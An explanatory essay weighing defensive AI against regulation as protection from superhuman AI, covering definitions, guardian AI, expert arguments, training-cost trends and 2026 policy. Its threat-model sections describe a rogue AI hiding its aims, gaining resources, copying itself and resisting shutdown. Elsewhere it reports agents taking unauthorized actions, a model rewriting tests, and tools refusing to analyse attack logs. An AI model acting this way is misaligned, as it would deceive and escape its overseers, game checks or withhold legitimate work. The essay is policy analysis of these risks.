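# Arguments for and against relying on defensive AI to protect people from dangerous superhuman AI

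## What defensive AI is and what it would have to stop

Defensive AI is AI that people build or use to detect, block or limit harm from other AI systems, or from people using them. Banks and email providers already use simple forms of it to catch fraud and phishing. The dispute is over whether defensive AI could protect people from AI systems more capable than any human, and do so well enough to make laws restricting AI development unnecessary. Some people expect safety to come mainly from better protective systems, partly because they doubt that any law can stop every company and government from building dangerous AI. Their critics answer that an AI far more capable than humans would defeat any defenses humans had put in place.

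Much of the disagreement depends on which AI people have in mind, both as defender and as attacker. This is easy to miss because people use the same few words for very different systems.

### Basic terms

A *superhuman AI* outperforms the best humans at most of the tasks that matter in a conflict, including research, planning, hacking and persuasion. Definitions of superintelligence vary widely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the American lawmakers Sanders and Casar, sets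 a far lower threshold. It includes any AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, along with any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill could therefore ban as superintelligence a system that the DeepMind report would call human-level. When two people agree that nobody could defend against superintelligence, one may mean a human-level system and the other a system that can outperform an entire research field.

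*Alignment* means making an AI's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and training can instill something other than what they wanted. For example, a programming model trained to make software pass its tests is *misaligned*, in a small way, if it learns to rewrite the tests instead. A *rogue AI* is more serious because it acts against human interests and nobody controls it any longer. Most misaligned systems are not rogue, because their operators can still switch them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase "loss of control" for cases in which people also have no clear way to regain it.

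An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who make them. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and it cannot undo the release. Bengio and colleagues write that bad actors can also retrain such a model to remove its safety protections. People who argue that rules will fail often point to open-weight models for these reasons.

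The *offense-defense balance* compares the resources attackers need to succeed with the resources defenders need to stop them. It varies by field. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* suggests, for example, that infecting people may be intrinsically easier than curing them. The balance differs from the *capability gap*, which is how far the attacking AI surpasses the best AI available to the defenders. Defenders with a weaker AI can still succeed where defense is easy, and they can fail even with a slightly stronger AI if defense takes far more resources than attack. Forecasting the outcome of a contest between AIs therefore requires estimates of both.

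### Three things people call defensive AI

The most familiar defensive AIs are narrow protective tools, each of which watches for one kind of harm. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, compares them to an immune system. Developers train a model on large amounts of normal activity and on known attack patterns, and the model then flags whatever departs from normal. One of his examples is a screening model for companies that make DNA to order. The model compares every requested sequence with a database of fragments from dangerous organisms, and halts production if it finds toxin genes or suspicious combinations. Other narrow tools classify malware, write software patches or spot disease outbreaks early.

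AI can also make the world harder to attack. Much old software is written in C, a programming language that lets a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers have exploited such faults for decades. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a project called TRACTOR to translate C code automatically into Rust, a language whose design rules out most of these errors. The AI does its work before any attack, and engineers can test the translated program before they rely on it. The program then protects people without an AI running beside it.

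A *guardian AI* is a general and powerful system whose task is to stop dangerous AI systems. Nobody has built one. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), an essay drafted partly with AI, sketches several legal forms a guardian might take, including an "AI police". If a rogue model copied itself onto hacked servers in several cities, the AI police would trace the copies, cut them off from the network and shut them down. It would act only after the rogue model had broken a law, and only on the territory of the state that runs the police. AISafety.info attributes the general idea of powerful defensive AI in the hands of "good guys" to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others.

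Evidence about one of these systems does not easily carry over to another. A working fraud filter shows that AI can quickly recognize familiar crimes, but it is little evidence that a guardian could outplay a rival that is inventing new ones. The systems also require different levels of trust. If a malware detector fails, its users are poorly protected, whereas a misaligned guardian is itself a powerful AI with permission to act against others.

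### Three adversaries

The easiest adversary to picture is a person using AI, such as a criminal, a terrorist or a government agent. AI makes this person faster and more skilled, but the aim is still human, and police can still arrest the person. Over time, such a person can afford more help from AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and roughly $15,000 in eight.

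A rogue AI of roughly human ability has no owner to arrest. In what otto.barten and Martin call a "blitz", the system is superhuman at some things, such as hacking, but only about as good as a person at long-range planning. It attacks early, exploiting whatever weaknesses it finds, through cyberattacks on power and finance, blackmail, or attempts to get someone to make a known pathogen. Its odds may be poor, but a system that expects its developers to delete it could still try, since waiting would mean certain defeat. The phrase "roughly human" also understates the problem somewhat, because software can be copied perfectly, memories included, and runs faster on better hardware. Defenders might face many thousands of identical copies that share whatever each has learned.

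Another possible adversary is a rogue AI far beyond human ability, near the DeepMind group's bar for superintelligence. Otto.barten and Martin's other scenario fits this AI better than the blitz does. In it, the system makes itself useful, works its way into the economy and perhaps the armed forces, and hides its aims while it gains control of factories and other physical resources. It strikes only when people can no longer respond. Genewein and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations limit any machine. The claim that it would defeat a given defense therefore needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the definition of superintelligence.

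These cases overlap. An owner might order an obedient superhuman AI to seize power, perhaps believing that it would govern better than people do. That AI would not be rogue, since it would be following orders, but defenders would face much the same abilities as if it were.

The DNA screener shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a person with a grudge asks an open-weight model for help and orders the genes for a known toxin. The screener finds a match, the company halts the order, and the plan may well end there. Now suppose the adversary is the far-superhuman AI. It might design a pathogen that works by a mechanism biologists have not discovered, so that nothing in the order resembles a recorded threat. It might take over the screening software. Or it might attack through something other than biology, even if the screener works as intended. Nobody has tested this, so the example rests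 on reasoning about what such an AI could do. But it shows that a claim that a defense works is incomplete unless it specifies the adversary. Seth Herd made a similar distinction in a comment on otto.barten and Martin's essay. He thought defenses of the kind they describe would help against AGI but would not hold against a superintelligence that can innovate and strategize beyond human level, which makes them a stopgap for months to years.

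At the end of 2026, the best AI models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, according to Genewein and colleagues. The recent feats they list include autonomously finding nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafting patches for them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI offers the model only to security customers it has approved. Anthropic released a new general-purpose flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, and OpenAI released its own, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the new models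 on 206 tasks from fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chip design. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and so has both inside knowledge and a commercial stake, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026.

### What "regulating AI" covers

In this debate, regulation means binding rules on those who build or run AI. Proposed rules range from requiring them to pay for damage to banning them from building certain systems.

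Liability is the lightest. It forbids nothing in advance, but it makes a company pay for harm its system causes, which gives the company a reason to prevent that harm. Mandatory testing goes further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, set out principles for a law covering only companies at the *frontier*, meaning those that build the most capable systems. According to the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. A company with a much more capable new model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency said so, before using it to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. Amodei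 would leave companies' civil liability in place.

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can proceed. The Sanders and Casar bill would require this for advanced AI, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits, and its secretary would decide what counts as advanced and keep revising that definition.

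Governments can limit the computing hardware that AI companies need. The United States already bars exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China and restricts sales of the machines that make such chips. A government could also cap the computing power that anyone within its borders may use to train a model. Amodei supports the export controls but prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities over caps on computing power.

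Bans and treaties are the options furthest from relying on defensive AI. Sanders and Casar's bill would prohibit superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent its development everywhere else. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill is not law. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

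Regulation, as used here, does not include voluntary safety promises, which a company can drop, or public funding for defense. Nouri wants the US government to fund defensive models through DARPA and the national laboratories, which would give it a large role but restrict nobody. So someone who wants defense "without rules" may still want the government involved.

### Two questions

The dispute comes down to two questions that people often conflate. The first is whether defense can work, which depends on the adversary, the capability gap, the offense-defense balance and, for a guardian AI, whether anyone can align it. The second is whether defense can work without regulation. A defense might be good enough only if regulation first slows the attackers down or keeps the most dangerous systems out of reach while the defenders prepare.

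Nouri is hopeful about the first of these questions, mainly with human misuse in mind. He presents defensive AI as a third pillar alongside export controls and safer models, and does not claim that it could replace them. Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI so that risk prevention has time to catch up, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him rejecting a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied the same night that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned. Doubts about defense do not settle the matter in Casar's favor, because if a ban fails to stop even one dangerous project, people will have to rely on whatever defenses they have built by then.

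## The case for building defensive AI instead of regulating AI

Some people see defensive AI as more than a fallback in case a ban fails. They expect widespread access to AI to protect people, and they think restricting it would leave people less safe. The best-known versions of this argument come from people who run AI companies or have worked for them, and several have since qualified it.

### Who has made the argument

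Elon Musk and Sam Altman made the case for defensive AI in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI as a non-profit research company. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* includes a statement that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The journalist Steven Levy asked the two men whether OpenAI's work would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used it. *Should AI Be Open?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), quotes Altman's answer. Altman said that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

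Altman, at least, was not arguing against regulation. In an email to Musk that May, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world and promised that it would "aggressively support all regulation", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) includes the OpenAI founders' qualification that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely".

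Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in an interview with TIME on January 26, 2024 that society should open AI up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He rejected keeping AI secret in the hope that bad people would not get it. The contest would then be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said smarter, good AIs would take down a badly behaved AI, whether someone built it by accident or on purpose, and he compared this to the role of police and armies.

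Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. He compared this with Meta's social networks, where the company's stronger AI catches attackers who use smaller systems.

By late 2026 the four no longer agreed. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for "pacing" AI development, and that Zuckerberg did not. OpenAI generally keeps the weights of its most advanced models private, though it has said that it advances its mission by building "widely-available beneficial tools".

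LeCun's position has barely changed. He has left Meta and now promotes Project Tapestry, in which institutions from many countries would train a shared open model without handing over their data. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) gives the text of his speech at that year's UN Open Source Week, in which he called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also said that human-level AI would not arrive in the next two or three years. His confidence in defense therefore rests partly on a low estimate of how capable the opposing AI will be.

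Zuckerberg wavered on open release before returning to it. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported, and over the following year the company mixed open and closed releases. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, on August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models that run on a laptop, and promised the weights of its more capable Muse Spark 1.2. The same day, in *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

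Support extends beyond Meta. Nvidia leads the Open Secure AI Alliance, which favors open weights. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, argues that people need shared access to open AI for protection now that AI can be used to hack voting and benefits systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

### The argument step by step

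None of these people set out the whole argument in order. Assembled from what they have said, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Well-meaning people and institutions have more computing power, talent and money than malicious ones.
2. Their AI will be at least as capable as the attackers' AI.
3. When both sides have equally capable AI, the side with more resources wins.
4. Rules weaken defenders more than attackers, because defenders obey them.
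5. Society should therefore build defensive AI, spread it widely and not restrict it.

Some supporters of defensive AI would not go as far as this conclusion. Altman offered to support regulation, and Zuckerberg has accepted some limits on what Meta releases. But the argument for defense *instead of* regulation depends on something close to all five steps.

### Why regulation might make things worse

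Supporters also argue that regulation does harm of its own, for example by protecting incumbents. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, quotes a defender of open models who says that lobbyists for large companies are trying to persuade policymakers to require licenses, and that some of those companies would prefer not to compete with open source. Licensing could protect large companies because a startup and a giant might face similar paperwork, but the giant can spread the cost over far more sales. A law requiring developers to promise to cut off users who misuse their models would also end open release, because developers who publish weights cannot make that promise.

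This is a good objection to broad licensing. It is weaker against Amodei's proposed law, which would cover only frontier companies, though those companies could still lobby over the terms. Companies can also have a commercial interest in openness, just as they can in regulation. Nolan writes that Meta's recent models have fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness may set Meta apart. Lane, who agrees with Zuckerberg about open source, thinks that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

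LeCun called concentrated power "a much bigger danger than everything else" in March 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Zuckerberg gave an example in a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, which 新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. He argued that if only one person could afford a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer and more efficient than they are today. He also doubts that one benevolent superintelligence could look after everybody, because people's values conflict and it would have to side with some people against others.

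People who worry about rogue AI often share this fear. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI, and that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that open weights would solve the problem. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he points out that training the most advanced systems costs so much that few organizations will be able to do it, which gives those few immense power even if they publish the results. He would rather subject them to outside scrutiny and governance by several groups with different interests.

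The lawyer example also depends on the courtroom, where one person's lawyer can offset another's because each side gets a turn to answer and a judge decides. Someone who releases a pathogen does not have to win an argument, and households that each had an equally capable AI would still not have a vaccine by the next day.

An article in *Persuasion*, written in reply to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, grants that AI could help someone design a deadly virus. But it argues that the same AI might help develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even a universal one, and that a ban would block both uses. Bengio's answer to this kind of argument is that curing cancer somewhat later is acceptable if it avoids a serious risk of everyone dying. He also wants to speed up specialized systems with social benefits, which he considers much safer than general ones. The vaccine argument is strong against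 a ban on general systems but much weaker against testing, which the *Persuasion* article itself supports for at least the more powerful systems. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would not directly delay vaccine research, since it applies to using a new model to develop the next one.

### Resources and good intentions

The claim that well-meaning actors have more resources is easy to accept when the adversary is a criminal or a small terrorist group. Bengio concedes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that rogue organizations working on dangerous AI in secret would probably have less funding and fewer top scientists. The claim is weaker for hostile governments, some of which have plenty of both.

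But this claim is about people, and AIs do much of the attacking and defending. Having more well-intentioned owners helps only if their AIs also behave well. LeCun thinks they will. He told TIME that people set an AI's goals, and that the human drive to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from intelligence. Bengio replied in 2024 that an owner's goodwill may not be enough to guarantee the AI's behavior. Even an AI with an innocent goal may come to seek self-preservation or control, because both help with almost any goal.

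In 2026, agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cited such incidents in reply to Zuckerberg and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. The incidents show that respectable owners can lose control of what their AI does, so counting good and bad owners is a poor way to predict the outcome. They do not show that a more capable AI would turn on people in general.

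If the adversary is a frontier company's own rogue AI, the resource advantage may even reverse. The AI would start out on some of the best hardware in the world, and the company would be paying to run it.

### Whether defenders keep up

If the best AI model is openly released, attackers can download it the same day, so defenders can at most match them in model ability. LeCun's scenario, in which good AIs are smarter, therefore requires defenders to keep their best models private, as the leading companies now do. Zuckerberg avoided this problem in his 2024 letter because he assumed only that both sides would have similar models and expected computing power to decide the outcome.

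For most human misuse, it is plausible to assume that attackers and defenders will have equally capable AI, since few criminals can train a frontier model and most will use one that somebody else has built. Bengio accepts that a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help to counter a rogue one. His main worry in 2023 was that one AI might be far more intelligent than all the others. Someone could find a better algorithm and run it on the huge computing resources that already exist, which would leave the people in charge of the resulting system with "something like dynamite in their hands".

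Alexander had made a similar argument against OpenAI in 2015, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought Altman should worry about Dr. Amoral rather than Dr. Evil. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing to finish first. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join her and give her a head start. But if she then publishes her work, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on while she is still testing.

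*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives, until no developer could win while using a safety method that slowed it down or reduced performance. For example, a developer with a year's lead could spend six months on testing and still finish first, but if openness cut that lead to three weeks, a month of testing would put it behind. Bostrom still expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly beneficial, and he thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in the long term as well.

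Much of Alexander's argument depends on a very fast takeoff. His example was an AI about as smart as a cow on January 1 that is building a ring around the sun by February 1, and he conceded that OpenAI's approach made most sense if progress was slow. AI has advanced quickly since then, but not that quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released rival flagship models eight days apart, which looks more like Altman's world of many AIs than like a single runaway leader. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI systems did most of the research themselves. Bostrom's point about the race also does not depend on a sudden jump, and a close race makes it more pressing.

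None of this helps if the strongest AI has gone rogue. The argument assumes that the defenders' AI will be at least as good as the AI they are defending against, which would then be false.

### Whether more resources win

Even if the two sides have equally capable AI, the larger side may lose, because the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance. If stopping an attack costs fifty times as much as launching it, a defender with ten times the attacker's money will lose.

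Bengio objected in 2024 that a rogue AI could choose whatever form of attack most favors the attacker. His prime candidate was a biological weapon, which an attacker can prepare in secret and release all at once. The infection then spreads exponentially while the defenders look for a cure. He thinks human armies have rarely used such weapons because they cannot be sure the disease won't spread to their own side. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not have that worry, so the rarity of biological warfare between humans offers little reassurance.

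TIME's interviewer also objected to the comparison with police, saying that police and armies have a monopoly on force and that nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere and that many people have access to very powerful weapons. He has a point, since police can keep order in a country where others are armed. But police do much of their work after a crime. They arrest a murderer, for example, and society carries on. Defensive AI could work the same way against fraud, theft and most hacking, where victims can recover and defenders can learn from each attempt, but not against an attack that kills most people before anyone responds.

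### Whom the rules weaken

Supporters claim that rules hurt defenders more than attackers, partly because they doubt anyone can enforce the rules against determined attackers, and partly because of how the rules affect people who obey them. They have a good recent example of the second problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with closed commercial tools such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, the tools treated the logs as potentially malicious. The company turned instead to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run on its own machines, The Indian Express reports.

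That hindered a defender dealing with an attack. However, the obstacle was company safeguards, not a law, and companies can address it without opening every model. For example, they can approve security teams in advance, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber.

Rules can weaken attackers too. Most human attackers depend on AI trained by well-funded companies, so a rule that keeps the most dangerous weights private denies them models they could not easily replace. Bengio would restrict access only for superhuman systems whose developers cannot show that they are safe, so defenders could still use the safe ones. Whether this premise holds against human misuse therefore depends on the rule. A blanket refusal to discuss hacking hurts defenders badly, but a limit on releasing the most dangerous models may well hurt attackers more than defenders.

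If the adversary is a rogue AI, regulation would generally restrain potential attackers as well as defenders, because the companies that obey the law are also the ones most able to build such a system. A rule requiring them to test a model before using it would apply to the potential attacker itself, though it would still miss a secret project.

### Building defenses and spreading AI

The conclusion of the argument joins two recommendations, to build defensive AI and to spread powerful AI widely. A poll in Bengio's 2023 essay helps to separate them. He asked readers to estimate the probability of four statements, assuming no relevant change in society or regulation:

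- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

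P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Bengio left readers to choose the probabilities, so the ones here are only an illustration. Let P(A) be 50% and P(D) be 90%. If few people have access, and B and C each have a probability of 10%, the risk is about 1%. If wide access raises B and C to 90% each, the risk is about 5%. Supporters of openness can answer that wide access would itself improve the defenses, and it might, but to bring the risk back down to 1%, it would have to cut their failure rate from 10% to about 2%.

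Bengio accepts the recommendation to build defensive AI and wants far more research on safe AI that could counter rogue systems, though he "would not trust this alone to be a silver bullet". He rejects the recommendation to spread the most powerful general systems, which he would ideally leave to neutral international organizations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a less restrictive approach, in which developers would release each model as openly as a rigorous risk assessment allowed.

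Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This suggests Zuckerberg accepts more oversight than his slogans imply. He would let a company and its board decide which models are too dangerous to release, whereas Bengio thinks democratically chosen governments should decide.

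## The argument that dangerous AI may be built whatever the rules say

Limits on AI protect people only if everyone able to build a dangerous system obeys them. In *How Power Works*, the former British diplomat Carne Ross argues that neither government regulation nor self-regulation can work, because AI already runs in countless places, much of it out of sight, and the states and companies racing to build it have too much to gain. If he is right, people will sooner or later face a dangerous AI that the rules were supposed to prevent.

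Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons, which do not all count against the same rules. Some think rival governments will never agree to stop, some worry that models will be stolen or published, and some expect training to become so cheap that nobody could police it.

### Rivalry, secrecy and theft

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, so each company may carry on even if all would prefer a general pause. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma and describes the same problem between the United States and China. The leaders have little room to slow down. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed the ten best models within about 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. At that pace, a leader that stopped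 would lose its lead over the tenth model in four or five months.

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* extends the argument to governments. A state that sees a rival close to a decisive advantage has reason to copy or sabotage the technology, and neither side feels it can stop first. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain from a binding agreement if each could check that the other was keeping it. Rivalry is therefore a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but a weaker one to a treaty with inspections.

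Military sites are hard to inspect. Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that states may keep AI chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to let foreigners in. Even a government with no secret project would then struggle to prove that it had none. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so he has no incentive to exaggerate the difficulty.

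A thief could get around the rules by stealing a trained model instead of training one. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, stopping it could require extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he thinks even those might fail.

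Open-weight release has much the same result without any crime. A country can forbid its own companies to publish dangerous weights, but not foreign ones, and Ross notes that most Chinese models are open. Such a ban delays access only until someone abroad publishes a model of similar ability.

Ross compares AI with biological weapons, which are banned by treaty but easy to make and hide. He thinks nuclear arms control worked because only governments had the weapons. Judging by Barnett's figures, each comparison seems to fit a different stage. Training a frontier AI requires a huge industrial plant, much as building a nuclear weapon does. Once the weights exist, someone can copy them and carry them away, as with a pathogen. Rules are therefore most likely to work before training starts, and how long that remains true depends largely on how much training costs.

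### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding better training methods, so a given capability takes less computing each year. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. If the computing it needs falls by a factor of 3 every year, the same capability will cost about $4 million ($1 billion ÷ 3⁵) after five years. If it falls by a factor of 6, the cost will be about $130,000. The cost will fall even faster if computing also gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year.

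| Yearly fall in cost | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (better methods only) | $37 million | $4.1 million |
| 6× (better methods only) | $4.6 million | $130,000 |
| 4.5× (3× with cheaper computing) | $11 million | $540,000 |
| 9× (6× with cheaper computing) | $1.4 million | $17,000 |

The lower rate is close to a 2024 estimate that computing needs halve every eight months, or fall 2.83 times a year, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports. The higher one is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a capability score, C, and assumed that

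C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding C fixed, the computing required therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

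The estimate is fragile because small changes in k make a large difference. One Llama generation implies that the cost falls by a factor of about 4 a year, another implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. After five years, the billion-dollar run would still cost a billion dollars at a factor of 1, but about three dollars at 50, which is not credible. Barnett cites published estimates from 3 to 60.

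The gains may also be smaller for a small group. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. If future progress follows the same pattern, someone with $130,000 would not get the full benefit of methods that work best on very large training runs. A newcomer would also have to pay for data, staff and failed experiments. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left out models trained on the outputs of other models, a shortcut that a newcomer could take. The five-year figures are rough orders of magnitude, but even at the slower rate, a run that now requires a giant company's budget would fit within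 a small company's budget in five years.

For this reason, a fixed computing threshold becomes less effective over time. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill generally treats an AI as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, in about two years a developer could train an equally capable and dangerous model below the threshold, where the law would not cover it. If it falls sixfold each year, this would take about 15 months.

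The bill provides for annual adjustments to the threshold, which should work for some time. But each reduction means inspectors have to find more and smaller computing clusters, and Barnett thinks the approach would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train dangerous AI. Methods for splitting a training run across many small sites could make enforcement difficult sooner. His proposed regime would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, which is far more intrusive than inspecting data centers and much harder to verify. Amodei's capability thresholds would not become outdated in the same way, but regulators could apply them only to models they knew about.

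Defenders benefit from better methods too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", which lets everyone get more from the same budget. The biggest spenders reach a new capability first. By the time a smaller group can afford it, the biggest spenders are well ahead and have had time to study it.

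This is a good answer to the idea that cheap training must leave defenders behind, but it is less reassuring if the capabilities of older models are enough to do terrible harm. If a billion-dollar model can help design a pandemic pathogen this year, a $4 million model may be able to do so in 2031, however capable other models have become by then.

### The rules in December 2026

Some of the pessimism about regulation comes from the current state of the law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes American states writing their own AI rules because Congress has not passed a comprehensive law. The Standard reports that an executive order rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Scribner reports that the federal government can get up to 30 days of early access to models through a voluntary review. Nolan (2026),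 in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government had not published its rules for frontier models, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone follows them.

The most prominent commitment is also voluntary. On September 29, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behavior, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". On December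 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company breaks its promise, but the accord sets no penalty for doing so.

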